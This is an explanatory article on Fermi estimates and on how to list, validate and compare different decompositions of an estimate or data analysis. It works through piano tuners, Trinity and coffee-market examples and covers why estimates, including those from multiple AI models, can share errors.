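# Fermi estimates and open-ended quantitative analyses with several valid decompositions

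## What is a Fermi estimate, and why can it be broken down in several ways?

A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up or measure, made by combining quantities that are easier to guess. Physicists use Fermi estimates to check whether an idea is feasible before working it out in detail, and consultants use them to estimate the size of markets. World Bank economists have used the method to estimate the cost of a possible flu pandemic, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

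Most Fermi questions can reasonably be broken down in more than one way, so two careful people can use different breakdowns and reach different answers, or the same one. Similarly, one data set allows many defensible analyses. This is a practical problem for anyone deciding how far to trust several estimates, which may agree because they are right or because they all contain the same mistake.

The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to ask his students how many piano tuners there were in Chicago. NASA's teaching page *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* gives the usual working. Chicago has about 3 million people, or 750,000 families of four. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, completes 1,000 tunings a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners. An unstated assumption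 is that each piano is tuned once a year. If each is tuned every two years, the city needs 75 tuners.

Written without numbers, the working is a formula:

tuners = (population ÷ people per family × share of families with a piano × tunings per piano per year) ÷ tunings per tuner per year

A formula like this, which expresses the target in terms of other quantities before any numbers are put in, is called a decomposition, and those quantities are its factors. Other formulas would also work. Conrad (2017), in *Physics Puzzler*, a column for physics students, points out that the piano-tuner question has several solutions. Someone who knows that a town of 100,000 has four tuners could multiply by thirty to get 120, without estimating anything about pianos.

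Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, give another example, the number of dump trucks needed to empty Mount Everest. One can divide the mountain's volume by a truck's volume, or work out the truckloads in Mount Rainier and multiply by the number of Rainiers that would fit into Everest. They note that the choice depends on what a person knows. Their test set for language models, realFP, contains 928 Fermi questions, each with a worked solution that they describe as only one possible way of approaching the answer.

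### Orders of magnitude and log error

NASA expects the figure of 150 to be wrong by no more than a factor of 2 or 3, and rules out 15 and 1,500. Both are statements about ratios, and the usual measure of error for Fermi estimates is a ratio too. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The log error of an estimate is

log error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

so that 0 is a perfect answer, +1 is ten times too high and −1 ten times too low. A factor of 2 comes to 0.30 and a factor of 3 to 0.48. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if its log error lies within 0.5 of zero, which allows a factor of about 3.2 either way. Beyond 2, a hundredfold miss, they call it catastrophic.

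Fermi's best-known estimate, of the yield of the first nuclear explosion, can be checked against later measurements. He watched the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 from about ten miles away, and dropped small pieces of paper before, during and after the blast wave passed. The blast carried them about two and a half metres, and from this he estimated a yield of 10 kilotons of TNT. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, re-analysed debris from the site and put the yield at 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. The earlier official figure was 21. Fermi's log error is about −0.39 by the newer figure and −0.32 by the older one.

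His memorandum does not explain how he got from metres to tons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs the calculation from two main factors. The movement of the pieces of paper implies that the passing blast wave carried about 1.5 kilotons of energy. According to a theoretical result that Fermi probably knew, the wave would still carry about 0.15 of the bomb's energy by the time it reached him. Dividing 1.5 kilotons by 0.15 gives 10 kilotons.

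A logarithmic scale treats an answer that is ten times too high as being as wrong as one that is ten times too low. If the true number of tuners is 150, an answer of 15 differs from it by 135 and an answer of 1,500 by 1,350, although each is wrong by a factor of ten. Ordinary averages are also skewed towards high answers. The ordinary mean of 15 and 1,500 is about 758, while averaging their logarithms and converting back (the geometric mean) gives 150. The answers in realFP also range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, which is too wide a range to compare errors on an ordinary scale.

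A long chain of guesses can be more accurate than it looks, mainly because errors in different factors can partly cancel. Fermi estimates multiply and divide, and logarithms turn this into adding and subtracting. Guessing one factor at twice its true value adds 0.30 to the base-10 log error of a product, and guessing another at half its true value subtracts 0.30. If nine factors are each typically wrong by a factor of 2 and all the errors push the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 512. If the directions of the errors are independent, the typical log error grows only with the square root of the number of factors, to 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, or a factor of 8. An estimator who is optimistic about everything violates this assumption of independence.

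### One market, three routes

Suppose someone wants to know how much people spend per year in the coffee shops of an American city of one million. Every figure in the table is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Route | Formula | Assumed figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from national sales | national coffee-shop sales × city's share of population | $50 billion × 1/340 | about $147 million |
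| B, from customers | customers × visits per week × weeks × spending per visit | 500,000 × 1.5 × 52 × $6 | $234 million |
| C, from shops | shops × customers per day × days open × spending per visit | 400 × 250 × 360 × $6 | $216 million |

The highest and lowest results differ by 0.2 orders of magnitude, which counts as agreement for a Fermi estimate but may not be close enough for someone about to sign a lease.

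Route A is top-down because it starts with a large known total and scales it down. Routes B and C are bottom-up because they start with one unit, a customer or a shop, and multiply up. People use these labels inconsistently. Bain's *Coffee Shop Co*, a practice case for applicants to the consulting firm, describes a top-down approach as starting with a large number, such as the total relevant population, and narrowing it. By that definition, Route B could also be top-down, since it can start with a million residents and narrow them to the half who use coffee shops. It can also start with a single customer, who spends $468 a year, and multiply by 500,000. The product is the same either way, so it is safer to compare the formulas than the labels.

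The formulas also show which factors the routes share. B and C both multiply the number of visits per year by the $6 that a customer spends per visit. B uses 39 million visits and C uses 36 million, so the close agreement between their totals supports only the visit counts. If customers really spend $4, both totals are 50 percent too high, even though they agree just as closely. The corrected totals would be $156 million and $144 million, on either side of Route A, so an error in the $6 figure could explain the whole gap between A and the other two routes.

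Routes A and B both use the city's population, A directly and B through its 500,000 customers, who are half of the residents. Route C does not use the population unless the estimator doesn't know how many shops there are and guesses one for every 2,500 residents.

Some of the assumptions are easy to check. FRED's *Revenue for Snack and Nonalcoholic Beverage Bars, All Establishments, Employer Firms* (2024) covers the official category closest to coffee shops and reports revenue of $64.0 billion for 2022. That category is wider than coffee shops, so $50 billion is plausible. Using the full $64.0 billion would bring Route A's estimate to $188 million and close most of the gap with Route C.

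The routes may also measure slightly different things. Route B, as set up here, counts only residents, while the customers in Route C include commuters and tourists. Bain's case avoids this mismatch by restricting the question to residents at the start. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the precisely defined quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Two routes can check each other only to the extent that they have the same estimand.

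### Another formula or another number

Two people can both take Route B and still disagree. If one assumes 1.5 visits a week and the other assumes 3, they get $234 million and $468 million. They use the same decomposition with different input values, so a survey of how often people buy coffee would resolve their disagreement. Route C has a different structure. It depends on the number of shops and the number of customers each one serves, which that survey wouldn't measure.

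If every factor were exactly right, all valid decompositions of the same quantity would give the same answer. Their answers differ only because the guesses are inaccurate. The choice of decomposition determines which gaps in one's knowledge affect the result, so it is sensible to prefer a formula whose factors one knows well.

Changing the decomposition can affect an estimate less than changing a single input. The three coffee decompositions give answers that differ by at most a factor of 1.6. In the Trinity reconstruction, Katz also considers a 1940s Los Alamos numerical calculation that puts the share of energy left in the blast wave at about 0.016 instead of 0.15. Using that value in the same formula raises the estimated yield from 10 kilotons to about 90, which is impossible.

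Conrad gives a milder example, estimating how many Olympic swimming pools Americans could fill with the coffee they drink in a day. The method is sound. Conrad divides the daily volume of coffee by the volume of a pool and gets about 100 pools, with a hoped-for range of 50 to 200. But Conrad, who admits to having little idea how large a pool is, guesses 1,000 cubic metres. An Olympic pool is 50 metres long, 25 wide and at least 2 deep, so it holds at least 2,500 cubic metres. Correcting the pool's volume alone lowers the answer to about 42, just outside the range.

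A good answer can also come from a bad decomposition. Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, to write out its solutions, and asked it how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The reference solution multiplies 1.27 million people airborne worldwide by Europe's share of the Earth, 6.7 percent, to get 85,090. T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000, which scored 0.98 out of 1. Asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, it correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean, but it used the wrong volumes and answered 10, where the reference is about 5,583. Current models are far better than T5, but a score based only on the final number still cannot distinguish a bad decomposition from bad inputs.

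### When the data are fixed

In a Fermi estimate, the estimator has to come up with both the formula and the numbers. In many data analyses, the data and the question are given, and nearly all the analyst's choices are about how to structure the analysis. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much a loyalty app raised sales at a coffee chain. The chain introduced the app in half of its 400 shops and has two years of weekly sales for every shop.

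The analyst has to decide whether to exclude shops that closed for refurbishment or opened halfway through the study period. The analyst also has to choose covariates, which are other variables, such as neighbourhood income, that the analysis can adjust for. The model could compare average sales in the two groups of shops, or compare each shop with its own past, in dollars or in percent. An analytic choice is any point where more than one option is defensible. Six such choices make 64 possible analyses with two options each, and 729 with three.

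Some of these choices look technical but change which quantity the analyst estimates. If the app works by bringing people in more often, an analyst who adjusts for the number of visits removes that part of its effect. The analyst then estimates only the effect on spending per visit, which may be close to zero even though the app raised sales a good deal. Two analysts could therefore report different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. AI agents that analyse data face the same choices.

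### Why this matters for AI

People now routinely put one question to several AI models or have one model check another. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes two such features in Copilot. With Critique, one model drafts a research report and a second reviews it. With Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a third model summarises where the two agree and diverge. Microsoft tells users on its help page that they can then choose between the outputs "with higher confidence".

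This rests on an old argument about averaging. As Fortuna and Bertalanič state it, if the errors of N answers are unbiased and independent, the error of their average falls as 1/√N. The average of a hundred answers would then have a tenth of the error of one. The same intuition supports using panels of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that such judges share errors, even when they come from different companies, so their consensus can look stronger than it is.

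The evidence is mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 difficult multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than expected by chance, though the excess was statistically significant for only two of the three pairs. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a vote among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than process reward models, which are trained to grade reasoning step by step. It attributes the vote's success mainly to how weakly the voters' errors are correlated.

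Fermi questions are convenient for studying the errors that models share. The error in a Fermi estimate has a size and a direction, so one can measure how much error two models have in common and how much would cancel if one averaged their estimates. Wrong answers on a multiple-choice test show only whether the two models chose the same option. If the models write out their steps, a reader can also check whether two answers of about $220 million both assume that a cup of coffee costs $6.

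## How can the possible decompositions be listed, and when do two count as different?

Anyone comparing the steps behind two estimates, or listing the possible decompositions of a question, needs to test whether each formula is sound and whether it really differs from the others. Small changes of wording can make one formula look like several. Researchers who grade students' solutions, write prompts for language models or sort data analyses have each worked out some of these tests, which fit together fairly well.

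### What makes a decomposition valid

The formula must give the right result whenever every factor is exactly right. Formulas that use averages often fail this test. Suppose a coffee shop has two customers. One comes five times a week and spends $4 each time, and the other comes once and spends $10, so together they spend $30. The average customer makes 3 visits, and the average of $4 and $10 is $7, but 2 customers × 3 visits × $7 is $42, which is 40 percent too high even though both averages are correct. The last factor has to be the average over visits, $30 ÷ 6 = $5. Route B for the coffee-shop market could go wrong in the same way, so its $6 must be the average per visit.

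The units also have to reduce to the unit of the target. Fortuna and Bertalanič built this check into one of the prompts they gave to language models. The model first writes an equation in symbols only, checks that its units match those of the answer, and then puts in numbers.

Students often fail this test. Segura and Ferrando (2021), in *Classification and Analysis of Pre-Service Teachers' Errors in Solving Fermi Problems*, found 461 errors in trainee teachers' plans for estimating how many people, tiles, blades of grass or cars are in a given space. One trainee wanted to divide the length of a car park by the area of a car, but metres divided by square metres cannot give a number of cars. Another divided the area of one parking space by the area of the whole car park. The square metres cancel, but the fraction is upside down. Treating "car" as a unit exposes the mistake, because square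 metres per car divided by square metres leaves "per car" instead of "cars".

A formula can have the right units and still estimate the wrong quantity. One trainee, asked how many tiles lie between two buildings, proposed counting the tiles in a metre and multiplying by the distance. The result is a number of tiles, but it covers only a single row. Misjudging the kind of magnitude was the most frequent type of error, accounting for 100 of the 461 cases, 46 of them from the tile problem. The mismatch between residents and tourists in Routes B and C is a milder version of this error.

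Finally, someone has to be able to estimate the factors. Total sales always equal sales per resident times the number of residents, but this is useless if the only way to find sales per resident is to divide total sales by the population. In another prompt, Fortuna and Bertalanič tell the model to label every quantity as known, bounded or dropped. A quantity is bounded if the model can defend a low and a high value for it. If the model can't, it has to drop the quantity and restructure the estimate to do without it. Whether a factor can be estimated also depends on who is estimating. A café owner, for example, can guess the number of customers per day far better than most people can.

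### What makes two decompositions different

Two formulas are the same decomposition if the numbers in one determine the answer of the other. Replacing the last three factors of Route B with $468 a year per customer is algebraic rewriting, because $468 is 1.5 × 52 × $6 and requires no new guess. Route B's numbers do not determine how many shops there are or how many people each one serves, so Route C is a different decomposition.

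Two formulas can pass this test and still share most of their inputs, so it helps to list the shared inputs too and give the most weight to the uncertain ones.

| Pair | Algebraic rewriting? | Shared inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | The city's population | Different, because the population is well known |
| A and C | No | None, if the number of shops comes from a map or register | The most different pair |
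| B and C | No | Spending per visit ($6) | Different for visits, the same for spending |

The shared $6 matters more than the shared population because the $6 is a guess, whereas a census gives the population quite accurately. The second of the two tests is a matter of degree, unlike the first, which gives a yes or a no.

Inputs with different names can also come from the same source, so the formulas alone may not show everything that two decompositions share. Albarracín and Ärlebäck (2019), in *Characterising mathematical activities promoted by Fermi problems*, draw each solution as a tree of smaller problems and mark whether the solver gets each number by guessing, by measuring or experimenting, by looking it up, or by collecting statistics.

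They apply this to two pupils' plans for estimating how many text messages people in Catalonia send in a day. One pupil would survey a balanced group of acquaintances and multiply their average by the number of inhabitants old enough to have a mobile phone. The other would ask ten teenagers, ten adults and ten older people, weight each group's average by its share of the population, and multiply the result by the whole population. The plans have different trees, and neither is a rewriting of the other. But both depend on a small survey, so if both pupils ask people around the same school, unusual local texting habits will affect both answers.

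### Starting from templates

The quickest way to list decompositions is to check which general patterns fit the question. Fortuna and Bertalanič wrote six such patterns as instructions to get several models to use different decompositions, but accuracy did not clearly improve. The table applies the six patterns to the coffee-shop question.

| Template | Formula for the coffee-shop question | What it adds |
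|---|---|---|
| Top-down | national sales × city's share of population | Route A |
| Bottom-up | customers × visits × spending, or shops × customers × spending | Routes B and C |
| Rate × time | shops × takings per hour × hours open | Sometimes only Route C again |
| Physical dimensions | shops × floor area × sales per square metre | A new route that shares the number of shops with C |
| Known reference quantity | another city's sales × ratio between the two cities | A new route |
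| Bounds | √(lowest defensible total × highest defensible total) | No formula of its own |

The rate-times-time row shows that a list of templates is not yet a list of decompositions, because whether a template gives a new route depends on where its numbers come from. If a shop takes $125 an hour and opens for 12 hours on 360 days a year, 400 shops take $216 million a year, the same as Route C. This match is expected if the estimator got the $125 by spreading 250 customers at $6 each over 12 hours. An estimator who has seen a shop's till records could use the same formula without guessing the number of customers or the $6, which would make it a largely new route.

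Bounding is a way of handling uncertainty that can be combined with any of the other templates. Someone who is sure that the total lies between $50 million and $800 million can take the geometric mean, $200 million, but must already have some basis for the two limits.

Templates are cheap and need no data. They don't show which routes people actually take, and nothing guarantees that six patterns cover every question.

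### Sorting what many solvers do

Researchers in mathematics education start from solutions instead. In *Problemas de estimación de magnitudes no alcanzables*, Albarracín and Gorgorió (2013) collected 538 plans from 216 pupils aged 12 to 16, who only had to explain how they would find the answer. The six problems included the number of tickets a school could sell for a concert in its yard, the number of drops in a bucket and the number of one-euro coins in a safe of one cubic metre.

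Of the 538 plans, 230 broke the problem into parts and 31 solved a smaller version and scaled it up. Another 160 contained no strategy, 96 proposed counting everything and 20 relied on asking someone else. One pupil suggested comparing the problem with a known real situation. The researchers judged that 123 plans would work in practice and 154 would work only on paper, mostly because they involved counting an enormous number of things.

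Albarracín and Gorgorió (2014), in *Devising a plan to solve Fermi problems involving large numbers*, developed this into a classification that later studies use. Two of its six categories, getting the figure from an external source and counting exhaustively, avoid decomposition altogether. The other four are:

- reducing the problem to a smaller one and scaling up in proportion;
- using a concentration measure, such as people per square metre;
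- iterating a base unit, which means dividing the whole by the space that one element takes up;
- distributing the elements in a grid and multiplying rows by columns.

The last three look quite different on paper. For a schoolyard of 40 by 25 metres in which each person needs a square of half a metre by half a metre, the grid gives 80 × 50 = 4,000 people. The base unit gives 1,000 ÷ 0.25 = 4,000, and the concentration measure gives 1,000 × 4 = 4,000. They agree because they rearrange the same numbers. If L and W are the sides of the yard, and l and w the sides of one person's square, then

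(L ÷ l) × (W ÷ w) = (L × W) ÷ (l × w) = (L × W) × people per square metre

By the rewriting test, this is one decomposition. The strategies differ only if the solver gets the last number in different ways, for example by measuring one person or by counting the people in a marked-out square, which also accounts for the gaps between them. Even then, all three depend on the size of the yard. Categories that are useful for teaching can be too fine for someone who wants independent checks.

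A study at the University of Valencia gives the clearest evidence of how often people use each strategy. In *¿Qué estrategia es mejor para un problema de Fermi?* ("Which strategy is better for a Fermi problem?"), Segura and Ferrando (2023) analysed 896 solutions by 224 trainee primary teachers. Each trainee wrote plans for four problems: students standing on a porch, tiles between two buildings, blades of grass on a plot and cars in a car park. Coders sorted the plans into linearisation (the grid), base unit, density (the concentration measure) and incomplete. Two coders working independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

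The base unit was the most common strategy, with 407 solutions or 45 percent. Density was used in 170 solutions and linearisation in 166, about 19 percent each, and 153 solutions were incomplete. Most trainees switched strategies at least once. The researchers called 66 trainees very flexible, meaning they used at least two valid strategies and switched on two or more problems. Another 89 switched on one problem, and 69 did not switch.

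Flexible trainees made fewer errors. Only 3 of the 66 very flexible trainees had an incomplete solution, compared with 87 of the other 158. The definition of flexibility exaggerates this gap, because it counts only valid strategies. A fairer comparison is among the 134 trainees who completed all four problems, where the very flexible ones averaged 0.73 mathematical errors and the others about 1.5. Knowing several strategies may help people avoid errors, but people who are good at measurement may also find it easier to switch strategies.

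Segura and Ferrando also asked 81 experts, mainly mathematics teachers and lecturers, which strategy suited each problem best. For the grass, 83 percent chose density. For people on the porch, 43 percent chose the base unit and 42 percent density, and the experts were also divided on the tiles and the cars. They associated the base unit with speed, which makes sense because it takes two arithmetic operations and linearisation takes three. They linked density and linearisation more often with accuracy and rigour. On every problem except the grass, two strategies counted as favoured by the experts; for the grass, only density did. Only 71 of the 224 trainees used a favoured strategy on every problem.

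Sorting real solutions shows how often each decomposition is used, which templates cannot show. However, the list includes only what one group of people thought of, and here only for one kind of question. In *The role of context for characterising students' strategies when estimating large numbers*, Albarracín, Ferrando and Gorgorió tried to identify all the strategies that 16-year-olds developed for counting elements on a bounded surface. This is realistic when every problem has the same geometry. Estimating the size of a coffee market has no such common structure, and the possible decompositions depend on what data exist.

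### Asking a model for a list

A language model can list decompositions for any question in seconds. Sevinc and Schorcht (2025), in *Testing AI Companion for Solving the Fermi Problems*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o around New Year 2025, with web search turned off. They gave it three pairs of Fermi problems. In each pair, one problem involved a space of known or easily found size, such as Central Park, an Olympic pool or a one-cubic-metre safe, and the other did not. They asked it to list all solution methods for each problem and compare how useful they were.

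Most of the methods on the list were familiar from the 2014 categories. Sevinc and Schorcht classed three as adaptations of known methods: assuming a figure from personal knowledge, running a small trial and scaling up, and consulting historical or statistical data. They considered one method, adjusting for packing efficiency, completely new. Coins leave gaps when they fill a safe, so dividing the safe's volume by a coin's volume gives too high a number.

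This useful correction bears directly on whether the formula holds. A one-euro coin has a volume of about one cubic centimetre, so simple division gives a million coins. If loose coins leave 40 percent of the space empty, the answer is 600,000. But the adjusted formula still uses both inputs of the simple one, so it improves the same decomposition and isn't an independent check on it. The three adaptations are mostly ways of getting a number, and any of them could supply a factor in an existing formula.

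The test was small and GPT-4o is an old model, so newer models may well give longer lists. Those lists would still need checking for validity and duplicates, and they wouldn't show which method a model uses when nobody asks it for alternatives.

### Extracting choices from finished work

Data analyses often involve too many possible choices to list in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reconstructs these choices from completed analyses, using a pipeline of scripts and language-model prompts. The pipeline has no fixed list of categories, and a person reviews the uncertain cases.

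The pipeline first sorts every line of each analysis script into passages that make an analytic decision and passages that do not, such as code for loading files or drawing plots. It then divides the accompanying write-up into claims and links them to the code. This produces raw decision points, each a single action in a single analysis. In the loyalty-app example, one analyst might drop shops that closed for more than four weeks, and another might keep only shops that were open for at least 100 of the 104 weeks.

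The next step merges raw decision points that do the same thing into options. Two decision points belong together if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did. For example, if the two rules for closed shops leave the same shops in the data, they are one option even if their wording differs. This test is close to the rewriting test for formulas. When in doubt, the pipeline keeps decisions separate, because a wrong merge "fabricates consensus" and a later step can still merge separate decisions.

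Options that compete with each other then form a fork. Two options compete if a competent analyst couldn't use both in the same script, except by running one as an extra check. An analyst can exclude closed shops and also adjust for neighbourhood income, so these belong to different forks. Measuring the main outcome in dollars and measuring it in percent belong to the same fork, because the analyst has to choose one. As a safeguard, the pipeline automatically separates options that occur together in two or more analyses.

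Balaji and colleagues tried this on 223 analyses of one data set, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. All of them examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Typical forks were how to treat players without a skin-tone rating and whether to enter skin tone as a continuous scale or in groups. The pipeline found 3,946 raw decision points, which it reduced to 777 options in 317 forks.

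Most of these forks are rare. In one run of the pipeline, only 40 came up in more than ten analyses. The researchers call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options, which measures how divided the analyses are, is more than 1.5. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses in each option, counting "never reached" as an option. An even split between two options gives 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks qualified.

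The total of 317 is uncertain. Ten repetitions of the fork-building step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, and the preference for splitting probably makes all these totals too high. Three of the researchers also checked samples by hand and found that some forks combined two questions (which variables to include and how to transform them). The common forks are much more stable, and a second run from scratch reproduced all 40 that came up in more than ten analyses.

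Reading the code was important because write-ups omit some choices. Between 7 and 9 percent of decisions were silent, meaning that they appeared only in the code. This rate is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading. The write-ups alone revealed only about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53 percent in the human ones, presumably because many descriptions are too vague to identify a specific choice. Fermi estimates can contain silent choices too, such as the unstated assumption in NASA's piano-tuner calculation that pianos are tuned once a year.

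### When is a list complete enough?

Lists fixed in advance can miss a lot. Bertran and colleagues, who generated the AI analyses in the case study, had sorted the agents' decisions into a scheme with 21 slots. Balaji and colleagues report that 33 percent of the 1,120 items they extracted did not fit any slot. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91 percent of the eleven decision points in Bertran and colleagues' curated codebook. But 60 percent of the decision points that analyses most often reached had no counterpart in the codebook, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

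How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to check an estimate can stop after finding two valid routes that share no uncertain input, as Routes A and C do. Someone who wants the full range of defensible results also needs rare choices that could change the answer. For this reason, Balaji and colleagues widened their set from 17 forks to 36 when they studied which forks go with different conclusions. The wider set predicted an analysis's conclusion only slightly better, raising the cross-validated R² from 0.26 to 0.29 (1 would be perfect prediction). That looks like diminishing returns, although even 36 forks left most of the variation in conclusions unexplained.

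Ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed could help here. Many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. Balaji and colleagues describe their coverage of the full range of choices as unknown. Neither they nor the Fermi studies use these methods, so applying them here is only a suggestion.

Suppose 200 people answer a Fermi question and use 12 different decompositions, of which 4 occur once and 2 occur twice. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next answer will contain a new decomposition as the number seen once divided by the number of answers, 4 ÷ 200 or 2 percent. The Chao1 formula gives a rough lower limit for the total:

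decompositions in total ≥ number seen + (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

Here that is 12 + 16 ÷ 4 = 16, so at least four decompositions are probably missing. The two results are compatible, since the missing ones would all be rare. Of the 378 schoolchildren's plans that contained a strategy, only one was alone in its category, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next such plan would need a new category is about 0.3 percent. But the categories are broad, and the 230 plans that "break the problem into parts" could include many different formulas.

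Such estimates also apply only to the group that supplied the answers. A thousand answers from one model could show that it will produce almost no new options, but a market researcher might still know one that the model never uses. The estimates depend heavily on how well the answers are sorted. A method that splits when in doubt, as ForkSCOPE does, will treat some options as unique only because of their wording, and each of these would inflate the estimated number of missing options.

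## Why do estimates from different decompositions share errors?

Routes B and C for the coffee-shop market both assume $6 per visit, so an error in that figure carries over in full to the average of their totals. This matters more when the shared error is large relative to the other possible errors in each route.

### How errors add up in a product

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the log error of an estimate that multiplies n factors is the sum of their log errors:

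e = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

A factor in the denominator enters with a minus sign. The equation holds for errors of any size. JCGM (2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, notes that taking logarithms makes a formula of this kind exactly linear.

The standard deviation σ of an error describes its typical size, and the variance is σ². If the errors are independent, their variances add:

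Var(e) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

If n factors each have a standard deviation of σ, their product has a standard deviation of σ√n. This is the square-root rule from the earlier example of nine factors.

Breaking a question into more factors does not always make the answer more accurate, because each extra guess adds uncertainty. If each factor is typically off by 2x, the formula gives a standard deviation, on a log10 scale, of 0.30 for one factor, 0.60 for four and 0.90 for nine. The errors partly cancel, but only enough to make the total error grow more slowly than it would if they all pointed the same way.

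Splitting a guess into factors helps when the product of the factors is less uncertain than the original guess. If a direct guess has a log standard deviation of 0.60, a factor of 4, multiplying three factors with 0.30 each improves on it, because the product has 0.52. Four such factors only match the direct guess, and five do worse. It makes sense to replace a wild guess at the number of coffee drinkers with the city's population, which is well known, times a guessed share. Splitting the $6 into 1.3 items at $4.60 each is less useful. If the $6 has a log standard deviation of 0.10 and each of the new guesses has 0.08, the split raises the uncertainty to 0.11.

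Correlated errors make long chains worse. If every pair of factors has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the product becomes

σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)r])

If the factors' errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, two factors with errors of 0.30 each give a combined error of 0.48 and three give 0.66, so adding the third makes the estimate worse than the direct guess. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, list three desirable conditions for decomposing an estimate: the target is hard to estimate, the parts have smaller relative errors than the target would, and the parts' errors are not strongly positively correlated. They warn against relying on errors to cancel out. Two factors that are both 20 percent too high make the product 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

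Division cancels an error that changes both numbers by the same proportion. Route A divides the city's population by the nation's, so if the census misses 2 percent of people everywhere, the result doesn't change.

### How two routes become correlated

For Routes B and C, let s be the log error in the $6, and let b and c be the combined errors in everything else. Then

e_B = s + b and e_C = s + c

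Suppose s has a standard deviation of 0.10, b and c have 0.20 each, and all three are independent. Each route has a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The covariance of the two routes, which measures how much their errors vary together, is the variance of the shared part, 0.01. The correlation is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2.

Averaging the two estimates on the logarithmic scale gives an error of s + (b + c) ÷ 2. The separate errors contribute a variance of (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 4 = 0.02, but averaging does not reduce the shared variance of 0.01, so the total is 0.03, a standard deviation of 0.173. Two equally accurate estimates with no shared error would have given 0.158, so the shared price alone adds little error.

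An unclear question can add a larger shared error. "Coffee shop" might or might not include doughnut shops, bakeries with a few tables and kiosks in stations. If both estimators use a narrower definition than the person who asked, both totals will be too low. Suppose this adds a common error with a standard deviation of 0.20 in log10 units, a factor of about 1.6.

| | Shared price only | Shared price and definition |
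|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one route | 0.224 | 0.300 |
| Correlation between the routes | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of their average | 0.173 | 0.265 |
| Standard deviation of their difference | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The last row stays the same because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared errors, leaving b − c. The two routes would therefore look equally consistent with or without the problem of definition.

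An estimator may not even learn much about the separate errors from a small gap between the routes. If b and c follow normal distributions with the same spread, the difference between the routes is statistically independent of the error in their average. An estimator who already knows how large such errors tend to be therefore has no reason to trust the average more when the routes agree. Agreement is informative mainly when the estimator doesn't know this, because a small gap then suggests that the separate errors are small.

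Replacing Route B with Route A would remove the price that B and C share. If A were as accurate as the others and shared only the definition with C, the average of A and C would have a standard deviation of 0.255, hardly better than the 0.265 for B and C. Keeping B and C but settling the definition would lower it to 0.173. Looking for a more independent formula can be wasted effort if nobody has settled what the question means.

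In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects the ten in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same way.

The correlation between two of these resistors depends on how precisely the laboratory compares each one with the standard. When the comparison is as uncertain as the standard, the correlation is 0.5. When the comparison is ten times more precise, the correlation is 0.990. Reducing the errors that are not shared therefore raises the correlation, and the same happens with Fermi estimates. If only the price is shared, halving b and c to 0.10 each raises the correlation between Routes B and C from 0.2 to 0.5, although the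 error of their average falls from 0.173 to 0.122.

The guide also suggests treating whatever the estimates have in common as a separate input, which avoids the need to calculate correlations. The geometric mean of the two visit counts, 39 million and 36 million, is about 37.5 million, and multiplying it by the $6 price gives $225 million. This layout makes it clear that more research on the price would help, because the calculation uses two estimates of the number of visits but only one of the price.

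### What averaging cannot remove

The same reasoning applies to a whole set of questions with many answers to each. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the log error of answer k to item j, where an item is one question in a test set, as

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the estimator's overall bias, its average error over all items. The item-level part c_j is its average error on item j minus μ. The residual u_jk is the remaining error in a single answer. By construction, c_j averages zero over the items and u_jk averages zero within each item.

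Suppose a model's estimates average 0.1 too high over a test set and 0.4 too high on the coffee-shop question. Then μ = 0.1 and c_j = 0.3. An answer to that question that is 0.6 too high has a residual of 0.2, and one that is 0.3 too high has a residual of −0.1.

Averaging N answers to one item leaves μ and c_j untouched and averages only the residuals. Let A be the variance of c_j across items and B the average variance of the residuals. If the residuals are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

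μ² + A + B ÷ N

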